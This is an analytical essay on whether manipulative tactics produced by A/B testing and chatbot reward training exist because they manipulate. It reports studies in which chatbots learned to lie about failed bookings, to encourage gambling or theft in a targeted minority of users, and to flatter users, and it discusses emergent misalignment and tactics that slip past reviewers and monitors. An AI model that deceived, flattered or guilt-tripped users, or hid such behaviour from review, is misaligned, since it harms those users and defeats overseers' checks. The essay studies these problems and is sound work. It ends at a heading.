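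Using a reward model to choose among replies made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive, compared with a baseline effect of 7.3 points. Imitating successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the two methods worked better together. With the reward model choosing its replies, the smaller Llama rose from about 6 points to 9 and was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

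The number of choices may explain part of this gap. Keeping one conversation in four conveys two bits per conversation. Choosing one reply from 12 conveys about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12), and the chatbot does this at every turn, about seven times in an average conversation. Each choice also depends on what the participant has just said. The imitation data contained whole conversations, including their weak replies, and some of these conversations probably succeeded because the participant was in a receptive mood.

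However, adding more candidates brings diminishing returns. If the scores of replies follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The gain is also smaller if the replies are similar. For models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, choosing among 12 or 20 replies added an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. Repeated training can overcome this limit because each update shifts the whole range from which the next replies come. The experiments did not test this, since neither method repeatedly updated the chatbot on rewards for its own replies.

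A single good idea can increase persuasiveness as much as choosing among many options. The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions, assigned at random, which amounts to an A/B test with eight variants. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. That is almost the same gain as the reward model produced for Llama by comparing a dozen replies at every turn. Two other ideas from the literature on persuasion, appealing to the user's moral values and listening at length before arguing, made the model less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

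Ordinary training by a developer had a larger effect than either. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two were about the same size. Presumably OpenAI was not trying to make it better at changing people's political views. The share of claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower in the newer version.

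The successful methods all led models to make more checkable claims. Reward-model selection added about one such claim per conversation for the Llama models, and it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told the larger Llama to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims also did not change people's minds more, after controlling for the total number of claims.

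These results show that the two ways a tactic can arise because of its effect can differ in strength. Replies chosen because a reward model predicted they would persuade people did persuade them, whereas imitating conversations that had succeeded in the past had very little effect. The results do not show that the models were manipulating people. A participant who hears 20 relevant facts may have good reason to reconsider, although someone who cannot check them quickly enough might simply give in.

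### What repetition explains

On a historical account, one round of selection can be enough to give something a function. In Garson's rat example, nerves compete for a muscle fibre only once, and on his theory the winning connection still gains a function. The cancellation message also won a single test, but that test covered thousands of occasions. About 1,100 of the 10,000 customers who saw it stayed, roughly 300 more than the plain message would have kept. That difference decided whether the page would have a guilt trip, a yes-or-no choice that one bit can specify.

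A single test can give a message a function if the message is kept because of its effect on customers. An accident is different. If a flood destroyed all of the service's servers except the one that stored the guilt-inducing message, the message would have survived for reasons unconnected with what it does to customers, and a hundred floods would not change that. Repetition matters more as evidence that the message works. A useless message has a 2.5% chance of winning one test by luck, but only about one chance in 64,000 of winning three in a row.

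The service changes its page all at once after 20,000 customers, while training makes a slight change after each batch of conversations. It therefore takes many training steps for the rewards to explain a tactic's presence as fully as one A/B test does. This makes counting rounds a poor way to compare how far each tactic is there because of its effect on people. A better measure is how much difference that effect made to whether the tactic is there now.

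Repeated testing can explain more of a tactic's detail. At 2.3 bits a word, a message of 50 words contains about 115 bits, and the test supplied only one of them. The test explains why the page has a guilt trip, but not why the button mentions the team rather than the staff, which the marketer chose. A dozen more tests, each comparing two versions of a different feature, could pick out one page from 4,096 possible combinations, but much of the wording would still be the marketer's choice.

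Training can fit a tactic to its targets much more closely than A/B testing can. After enough training conversations, a chatbot might sound hurt when people leave after an hour of talking, hint at a secret when they leave soon after arriving, and say a quick goodbye to people at work, who tend to come back if it lets them go. If each habit survived because it worked on that kind of user, then both the goodbyes and the way the chatbot matches them to users have a function. A service could come close to this by running separate A/B tests for each group of customers, but each group would need thousands of people.

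Such a close fit would be strong evidence of selection in an animal that had never seen the behaviour before, but it is weaker evidence in a chatbot. Novels are full of characters who adjust their pleas to the listener, so a model can learn to do this in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for keeping a user.

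## Whether a selected tactic carries over to new situations

A chatbot that tailors its pleas to each user will often say things that nobody has said before. Suppose a user has to go and feed her tortoise, and the chatbot answers, "Lucky tortoise. Nobody ever hurries home to me." If no training conversation mentioned a tortoise, training never rewarded that sentence. The chatbot's policy, its rule for what to output, produced it in response to her message. The cancellation message, by contrast, has the same wording wherever it appears. If the subscription service launches a second product, somebody has to decide whether to copy the message or write a new one.

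### Why winning messages disappoint elsewhere

In A/B testing, designers judge whether a tactic will carry over to a new situation. A designer who copies a guilt-inducing message to a new site is guessing that whatever kept customers on the old site will keep them on the new one. She will often be too optimistic, partly because the effect measured in the original test was probably larger than the true effect.

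Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* why a winning variant can do worse after a test than during it. Companies choose the variant with the best measured result, which favours lucky variants as well as good ones. Suppose two messages each retain exactly 10% of customers, and 10,000 customers see each. The standard error of each measured rate is then 0.3 percentage points. On average, the winner will appear to retain about 10.17% of customers and to beat the loser by 0.34 points, and none of that advantage will last. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

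Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a correction for use at Meta. The exaggeration is worse when tests are noisy or when the company launches only very good results, and it is smaller when the real effect is large. The simplest correction pulls every result towards zero:

best estimate = measured effect × τ ÷ (τ + σ²),

where τ is the variance of the true effects in comparable past experiments and σ is the standard error of the new one. Suppose the true effects of the service's past changes had a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The guilt-inducing message gained 3 points with a standard error of about 0.41, so the formula cuts its gain to 1.8 points. Mudd and colleagues find this version too severe on very large effects, and their refinement would leave the message with about 2.8. They tried the refinement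 on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. On average, the refined estimates missed the second result by 21% less than the uncorrected ones did.

Designers also borrow ideas that worked for other people, and those come from a selected sample too. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter. Nudges reported in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, which small trials made worse. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges themselves, so the figures do not show what happens when the same message is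 used in a new place. They suggest that a designer who copies a message from a published success should expect a much smaller effect than the published one.

Even a real effect can change over time. *Evaluating for the long term*, which draws on a workshop with 26 experts, reports that effects often change size after the first few days, as the novelty wears off. When Pinterest introduced badges, the small marks that show something is waiting in the app, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. An effect can also reverse. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

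The experts thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But reversals were more common for changes to the quality of content, and a message that keeps customers by making them feel bad may be more like clickbait than like a typical change at Netflix.

The new customers may also differ from the old ones. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) describes how the mix of people in an A/B test depends on when the test runs and for how long, so a winning feature may perform worse than expected at launch. A test in January might include many people who bought a cheap subscription at Christmas and never felt much loyalty to the staff.

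The message keeps its function despite this. If it really saved one customer in a hundred rather than three, it may still be on the page because it saved that one. On a new site where nobody feels guilty, it still has that function but fails to perform it.

### Manipulation fitted to the user

A policy can adjust to a new situation without a designer. Williams and colleagues also tested this in their simulated-user experiments, in which a chatbot learned to lie about failed bookings. They used a language model to generate about 128,000 conversation openings, and the chatbot never saw the same one twice, so to earn high ratings it had to learn something that worked in new conversations. In each round of training, simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The update then made the chatbot more likely to talk as it had in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to talk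 as it had in the worst-rated sixteenth.

In one setting, the chatbot played a therapist to simulated users tempted by things like gambling, smoking or theft. Some users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The rest, described as independent, preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

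The researchers worried that words like "gullible" might reveal which users would reward the behaviour, so they ran another version in which the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The half of users who rewarded encouragement all liked red, and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible ones. In a further version, nothing in the openings distinguished the two kinds of user, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% with the others.

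A chatbot could learn from novels to tailor its pleas to the listener, but it could hardly learn from them to encourage gambling specifically in people who wear red armbands. Only the users' ratings linked the armbands' colour to that tactic, so the tactic's success explains at least whom the chatbot targeted.

The chatbots' learned behavior also spread to kinds of problems that the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to entirely different settings. A chatbot trained to advise people considering risky activities consistently lied about failed bookings, although its training had contained no bookings. But the spread was uneven. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

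Removing one form of a tactic from training may also lead a policy to learn another. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. With A/B testing, by contrast, if the service deletes its guilt-inducing message, nothing replaces it until someone writes a new one.

### Selling to new audiences

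El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on the reactions of whole audiences in three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products, and 20 simulated customers with different biographies chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what the customers said about both pitches.

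El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 other products. Llama trained with the second method wrote pitches that beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time. Human participants, asked which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, also chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The trained models also misled their audiences more often. GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product's description and flagged misrepresentations, such as a claim that a watch case was made of silicone when the description did not give the material. For Llama, the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou report this as a 14% increase, which is correct but amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The share of Qwen's news posts containing disinformation rose more, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's share on the same task fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

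The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but disinformation in election statements did not.

El and Zou call the harms a by-product, and the sales figures mostly support this. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, these pitches would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama's win rate gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. With the first training method, Qwen's misleading pitches increased by more than half while its win rate hardly changed.

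Training may still have selected for the false claims that did appear, which may have been rare but helpful. If pitches that mentioned silicone won more often than similar pitches that did not, and customers believed the claim, training may have favoured inventing materials because doing so persuades customers. El and Zou's totals cannot show this, because it would require comparing pitches that differ only in the false claim.

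### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can also make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, according to a finding by Betley and colleagues recounted in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, with "misaligned" meaning roughly that the model behaves in harmful ways its developers did not want. The same paper reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was trained on risky financial data, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

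Researchers disagree about how common this effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in very large ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly switch the models between aligned and misaligned behavior. The more recent *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work showing the effect across many models and training methods, but also work showing that the measured amount changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

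If the effect is real, by-products are a serious possibility. Suppose the companion company trains its chatbot on careless examples of stock tips, and the chatbot then starts telling departing users that nobody else cares about them. Some users stay, and they may be harmed just as much as if the chatbot had learned the line from users' reactions. But the training rewarded the model only for matching the tips, and no user's decision to stay helped produce the line, so the line is not manipulative by function. It could become so later if the company noticed that users were staying longer and kept the model for that reason.

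Some evidence suggests that the broad misconduct contributes little to the narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models mastered the task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success separating misalignment from task performance. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned overall with an equally low training error. But even if the two cannot be separated, that would not make the misconduct functional, since a by-product can be unavoidable.

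Training may instead strengthen something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that seem to correspond to a kind of character. Removing these directions throughout the narrow training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without that training made it misaligned. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If the cruel goodbye comes from a character the model learned from fiction, training on the stock tips only strengthened that character.

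*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists two other possible explanations: the model picks up on an intention or context implied by its training data, or properties of the training process are responsible. The paper describes the question as unresolved. Under any of the three explanations, a model could learn to say manipulative things without being trained on whether they work.

### How a new sentence could inherit a function

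The line about the tortoise presents the opposite problem. It resembles lines that training favoured because they kept users talking, but it never came up in training itself, so on a strict historical account it would have no function. Only lines that had come up in training could be manipulative by function. This seems wrong, because training reinforced a habit that can produce endless variations.

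Millikan's derived functions, which things inherit from whatever produced them, avoid this result. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains the idea with Millikan's example of a chameleon. The mechanism that rearranges pigments in the chameleon's skin has the *relational* function of producing a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on something green and brown, the mechanism has the *adapted* function of producing a green and brown pattern. Chameleons may never have had exactly that pattern before, but the pattern still has the *derived* function of hiding the animal from predators, because the mechanism produces patterns for that purpose.

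Under Roloff's definition, a new item has an effect as its derived function if three conditions hold. First, the producer's functions include both producing such an item and bringing about the effect. Second, the producer brings about the effect by first producing the item. Third, the producer made the item in roughly the way that earlier producers of its kind did when they succeeded.

Suppose rewards have given the chatbot a habit of turning whatever a departing user mentions into a reproach, because guilt made it hard for users to think about whether they wanted to stay. The habit has a relational function, since the reproach it is meant to produce depends on what the user mentions. When a user mentions her tortoise, the habit's adapted function is to produce a reproach about the tortoise. The habit works by making users feel guilty, which clouds their judgement and keeps them talking.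 The new reproach inherits each of these effects as a derived function, so it can be manipulative by function the first time anyone hears it.

The line about the tortoise does not have every function that the chatbot has. A duck's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but neither effect produces the other. Similarly, training may have given the chatbot the function of stating train times correctly, but the line does not have that function, because the chatbot does not get train times right by reproaching people.

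Garson finds derived functions an awkward way to readmit things that Millikan's copying requirement had excluded. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the theory, since they only redescribe relational functions in a particular setting. On this view, saying that the tortoise line has a derived function just means that the habit that produced it has a relational function and that this user mentioned a tortoise. If Roloff is right, the case for calling the line manipulative by function is exactly as strong as the case for calling the habit manipulative by function.

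If the habit has no function, the line has none either, so those who doubt that training copies anything may also doubt that the chatbot has any function to pass on. But Roloff notes that if things can gain functions by outlasting their rivals, as Garson believes, some of those functions will also be relational and will pass to new products in the same way. The idea of inheritance therefore does not depend on settling the dispute about copying.

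Web pages can inherit functions as well. Suppose the service tests a template that inserts the name of the columnist the customer reads most, as in "Margaret will be sorry to see you go", and keeps it because it makes people feel guilty. When the newspaper hires a new columnist, the page displays a sentence that no customer has seen before, and the sentence inherits its function from the template. The template differs from the chatbot mainly in range, because it can vary only a name, while the chatbot can turn anything a user says into a reproach.

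### Inheritance or by-product

Under Roloff's second condition, a manipulative line inherits a function from a rewarded behaviour only if producing the line is a way of doing what training favoured that behaviour for. This excludes many by-products. The heart makes a noise, but that is not how it circulates blood. Similarly, the chatbot trained on careless stock tips told users that nobody cares about them, but that is not how it learned to match those tips. Finding that the line and the behaviour come from the same model, or even from the same part of it, does not show that the line inherited a function.

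The chatbot that learned to lie about bookings after training on risky advice is harder to classify. The ratings may have reinforced a habit of telling users whatever would please them. In that case, a lie about a booking is a new product of that habit and inherits its function of winning approval by deceiving the user. Alternatively, training on bad advice may have brought out a generally dishonest character, as training on careless stock tips might. The lie would then be a by-product, even though the training rewarded users' approval and the lie happens to please them.

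The two explanations predict different patterns. If the lie comes from a habit of pleasing people, it should depend on the listener. The chatbot should admit the error to a user who clearly values honesty over good news, and it should have no reason to invent an error when the booking has gone through. A chatbot with a dishonest character might lie to users whether or not they value honesty, even when lying gains nothing. The selective encouragement of users who liked red fits the first pattern, but Williams and colleagues report no similar comparison for the lies that spread to bookings. Retraining a model with different rewards would be a more direct test.

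Roloff's third condition is that the producer must work in *roughly* the usual way. Millikan deliberately leaves the degree undefined so that a malformed heart can still count as a heart and a false belief as a belief. Roloff applies this to drugs that trigger the brain's reward signal without a rewarding experience. Garson and the philosopher David Papineau think the resulting drug-seeking gets no derived function from the normal learning mechanism, but Roloff thinks it does, because the mechanism still works in nearly the usual way. A chatbot that reproaches an automated program for saying goodbye probably meets the condition too, because its habit is operating as usual and only the listener is unsuitable.

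The case is less clear if the chatbot begins to sound hurt when a user questions its medical advice. It may be using guilt to keep her talking, as it does at farewells, or training may have made it sound hurt in general. The consequences for her could be much worse than staying up too late, but there is less reason to think the chatbot has this tone because it clouds people's judgement. Generalisation can therefore widen the harm a tactic does while weakening the claim that the tactic is manipulative by function.

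## What human review changes

Perhaps nobody at the companion company knows that its chatbot sounds hurt when users question its medical advice. At the subscription service, however, a manager can read the whole cancellation message in ten seconds before any customer sees it. If she keeps it, she has arguably chosen the guilt trip, even if she does so because of an A/B test result. Manipulative web pages might then be intended in a way that manipulative chatbot habits are not. How far this is true depends on what people review in each process and what they can learn from it.

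### Who sees what

People take part in every stage of an ordinary A/B test. A marketer writes the variants, an analyst chooses the measure, and a manager reads the result and decides what to launch. All of them can read the message, but they cannot learn from the result why it works.

Reading every variant is feasible even for a large company. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of Booking.com's 25,000 or so experiments a year would need about 2,100 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

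The people who train a chatbot make many choices too. They select the text it learns from, collect examples of ideal answers, recruit raters, decide how much weight each reward should have and set the tests that a new model must pass. But they do not write its replies. They can read a sample of them to look for a tactic such as sounding hurt, which they cannot find by reading the parameters because no single number represents it.

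A sample can easily miss a rare behavior. If the chatbot guilt-trips one user in 1,000, testers who hold 500 conversations have only a 39% chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). They would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a behavior that affected one user in 1,000 would have reached half a million people every week. Reading everything would not be practical. About 35,000 full-time readers would be needed to spend ten seconds on one reply per user, and users would already have received the replies.

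Testers can also look in the wrong place, as when standard tests did not reveal that a chatbot studied by Williams and colleagues targeted 2% of its users. A reviewer may see a tactic without recognising it. For example, a manager could read "I don't mind letting the team down" and find it charming.

### How testing spread manipulative interfaces

Shops held fake closing-down sales long before the web existed. From the 1970s, psychologists documented predictable errors that people make. In one experiment, people wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then said how much they would pay for a bottle of wine. The amounts varied about threefold depending on that arbitrary number. Some researchers hoped that governments and employers would use such findings to help people make better choices, but companies found them useful as well.

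Startups were looking for cheap ways to grow. In 1996 the email service Hotmail began adding an advertisement for itself to every message its users sent. Other companies got access to people's address books, often by deception, and sent invitations that seemed to come from the user. Specialists in this work, known as growth hackers, combined design, programming and marketing. They later turned from attracting users to making money from them.

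A/B testing let designers turn general psychology into particular designs. A designer might know that deadlines make people hurry, but not how long a fake countdown should last to make customers feel urgency without panic. The designer can find out by running an experiment with a few lines of code. Designers could also use the method for honest design questions. In 2009 Douglas Bowman, who had been a leading visual designer at Google, complained that a team there could not decide between two blues and was testing 41 shades.

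*Dark patterns* are interfaces that mislead, pressure or obstruct users for a company's benefit. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define them as the work of designers who *knowingly* confuse or manipulate people, but Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, argues that A/B testing can produce them by accident. For example, swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons on a mailing-list form might increase sign-ups because people press the wrong one. A designer who looks only at sign-ups could launch the new form without realising why they rose. According to Dickinson, US law on deceptive practices applies either way, because it depends on whether a design is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and does not require an intent to deceive.

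Luguri and Strahilevitz also measured how well dark patterns work. They told a representative sample of Americans that they were already enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan and varied how awkward it was to decline. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who stayed enrolled. Aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it but provoked a strong backlash, which the mild ones did not. A company that counts both sales and complaints may therefore end up with mild dark patterns, which reviewers are also less likely to notice.

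The two researchers suspected that dark patterns were spreading because companies' private A/B tests had shown them to be profitable. They couldn't confirm this because companies have good reasons to keep such results secret. A lawsuit against Amazon later made some of these results public.

### What Amazon's staff knew

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery, video and other services. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that customers could join with one or two clicks but had to go through four pages and at least six clicks to cancel. Amazon named the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and allegedly judged its success by how many cancellations it prevented. Amazon disputed many of the complaint's allegations.

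Amazon designed Iliad deliberately rather than arriving at it by accident through testing. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington quotes an internal document that gives the project's goal as improving Amazon's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". The sign-up pages are more informative about human review, because staff repeatedly tried to make them clearer and argued with executives about the results.

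According to the FTC, an Amazon team tested new wording on a small group of US customers in 2018. Customers who pressed a button labelled "Get FREE two-day shipping" had been joining Prime, in some cases without realising it. The team changed the label to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", replaced the link "Continue without fast, free shipping" with "No Thanks", and made the price easier to find. Subscriptions fell. That September, executives met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones, and the Prime department dropped the changes.

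The people at that meeting had different incentives. Amazon judged the Prime department largely by its number of subscribers, and the design researchers partly by how many customer frustrations they eliminated. When the researchers took the dispute to a more senior executive in 2019, he allegedly told the Prime department to improve the pages only "while not hurting signups". Amazon introduced clearer pages in September 2020, but executives reversed the changes a few months later because Prime was going to miss its financial goals.

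Some staff saw that the tests favoured the existing pages. In a 2020 memo, they called the company's approach short-sighted because its experiments had concentrated on sign-ups and used the confusing pages as the baseline. A clearer page will usually get fewer sign-ups in such a test because people who never meant to join are less likely to do so by mistake.

The fall in subscriptions does not show how many people had joined by mistake, because some customers may have understood both buttons and found free shipping more appealing than a free trial. Accounts also differed on what Amazon's staff understood. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington noted testimony from several employees that few people joined Prime unintentionally, and the executives whom the FTC sued denied that the process was deceptive. But one internal document called unintended enrolment "an unspoken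 cancer", and many customers who cancelled said in Amazon's surveys that they had not meant to join.

In September 2025, days before the trial, the judge found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing Prime's terms, according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he left open whether Iliad was a "simple" way to cancel. Amazon settled two days after opening arguments began, without admitting guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). The FTC announced that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon must also provide an easy way to cancel and a clear button for declining Prime, and the button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

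If the FTC's account is right, review did little to protect customers for several years. Employees noticed the problem, then proposed and tested clearer pages, but executives kept or restored the old ones because the clearer pages brought in fewer subscribers, a loss the tests had measured.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI had a similar disagreement in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update changed how the model used feedback from users, what it remembered about them and how recent its data was, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One change added thumbs-up clicks to the rewards, and such clicks can favour agreeable answers.

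The new model then went through several kinds of review. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff chatted with it in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests focused on harm a malicious user might do, and also covered questions about subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test that compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

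The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

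OpenAI released the update to users on 24 and 25 April. After monitoring it over the weekend, staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good.

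The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because, like the training, it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks. If flattery earned more clicks during training, it probably earned more in the test too, so a good result could not show that users liked the model for a good reason. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on those clicks.

Selection also happened twice in this episode. Training made some kinds of reply more common, and OpenAI then chose to launch a whole model partly because users approved of it. If flattery helped win that approval, it partly explains the launch, even though nobody at OpenAI chose flattery. Users may also have liked the model's better memory or more up-to-date information.

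OpenAI reversed its decision within days. According to the FTC, Amazon did not substantially simplify Iliad for US customers until 2023, under pressure from regulators. One reason for the difference may be that OpenAI's problem was easier to notice. A user can easily tell that a chatbot is praising a terrible idea, but a customer who does not know she has joined Prime has no reason to complain.

### When software writes the variants

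The manager's advantage over the chatbot's developers depends on having a page to read, and many companies no longer show everyone the same page. Amazon personalised one of its Prime sign-up pages using each customer's history with the company, eligibility for Prime and shopping basket, according to the court's order. Even simple personalisation can produce more versions than a person could read. A cancellation page with ten places for text and four options for each has over a million possible versions. A reviewer could approve all 40 pieces of text without seeing how a countdown looks beside a button that says "Remind me later".

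Language models can also do the writing, although the AI agent's drafts in *SAGE* still have to pass clinical review. If a company removed that review and let software launch the winner, people would choose little except the metric. The process would then resemble training on rewards, except that someone could still look up the winning text afterwards.

Such systems also make it harder to prove what happened to a particular customer. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Willis, who argues that when software creates and targets the material, enforcement agencies would face an impossible burden if they had to show which material deceived each consumer. This is one reason Dickinson gives for judging designs by their likely effect.

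Automation could also improve review. A language model can read a million versions of a page, or every reply a chatbot gives, which people cannot do. But the model may miss the same problems as the people who wrote its instructions. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot replaced one harmful tactic with another when a second model filtered its training data. Training or testing that continues under an automated reviewer will tend to favour whatever works on users and also passes the review.

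### Whether review creates an intention

If manipulation requires an intention, as some think, a reviewer might supply it. A manager who realises that the marketer's message shames people, and keeps it for that reason, intends to shame them even if the marketer meant no harm. An A/B test can therefore turn an unplanned tactic into an intended one. Training does not add such an intention if the companion company's developers have never seen their chatbot's pleas.

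This argument works only if the manager knows *how* the message keeps people, which the test did not show. If she doesn't know, she intends to keep customers but not to cloud their judgement. If she suspects that the message works by making customers feel guilty and decides not to ask, she is more to blame than a developer who had no way of finding out. But she can be to blame for a tactic without having intended it, so in many cases review adds responsibility without adding intention.

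Developers can also learn what their chatbot does. If testers report the pleading and the company keeps it because it holds users' attention, the company is in the same position as the manager who knows about the shame. Review makes this knowledge more likely for a web page than for a chatbot, but the intention depends on what people knew when they made the decision, whichever process produced the tactic.

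If functions are independent of what anyone now thinks about them, as Garson holds, the manager's knowledge does not affect whether the message has a function. One of his examples is male jealousy, which may have the function of making men wary of unfaithful partners. If it does, that is because of how jealousy was selected. Any function the cancellation message has would likewise come from how it was selected, even if a new manager took it for a sincere thank-you.

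Past choices are different because they are part of the history. If the manager liked a joke in the message and would have kept it whatever the test showed, its effect on customers does not explain why it is still there. On a historical account, keeping customers is then not the joke's function, even if it does keep them. By contrast, the executives in the FTC's account would presumably have kept the clearer pages if subscriptions had not fallen.

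Review can also change what a tactic is selected for. If the manager rejects every draft she recognises as a guilt trip, the only guilt trips that reach the test will be those she failed to recognise. Any that win have then been selected both for working on customers and for not looking like guilt trips. Raters can have the same effect in training if they mark down replies that strike them as flattery and reward flattery they take for sincerity. Careful review should still reduce the number of manipulative tactics, but those that survive may be harder to spot.

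### Purpose and effect in the EU's AI Act

Legislators have had to decide how much these intentions should matter. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative systems. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the version the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The system must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, one that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The final Act, from 2024, still covers systems with either the objective or the effect of such distortion.

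The word "effect" means that a company could break this rule without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. "Purposefully" seems to require intent, but it is unclear whose purpose counts when a system has learned a technique from rewards. Franklin and colleagues suggest looking for the purpose in the system's own behaviour. In the account they draw on, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will produce it, and benefits from it.

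By this standard, a chatbot that works out that a lonely user will respond to guilt may be purposefully manipulative. The toy chatbot with one parameter is not, because it predicts nothing, even if rewards have trained it to plead nine times in ten. Yet Franklin and colleagues say the point of requiring intent is to distinguish manipulation that happens by chance from a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome. The toy chatbot's pleading is hardly chance, because it became common by keeping users talking. A historical account of function would handle this case better than the requirement to predict, although Franklin and colleagues do not propose one.

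They also treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation, but note that people can recognise a guilt trip and still be manipulated by it. A regulator who looked only for hidden influence might therefore miss the plaintive goodbye, which the user can see.

The ban would not cover the original cancellation message, because a fixed piece of text is not an AI system, no matter how the company chose it. The ban could apply if an AI agent wrote and launched such messages, but an unwanted extra month of a newspaper subscription would rarely count as significant harm.

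## How to tell whether a tactic is there because it manipulates

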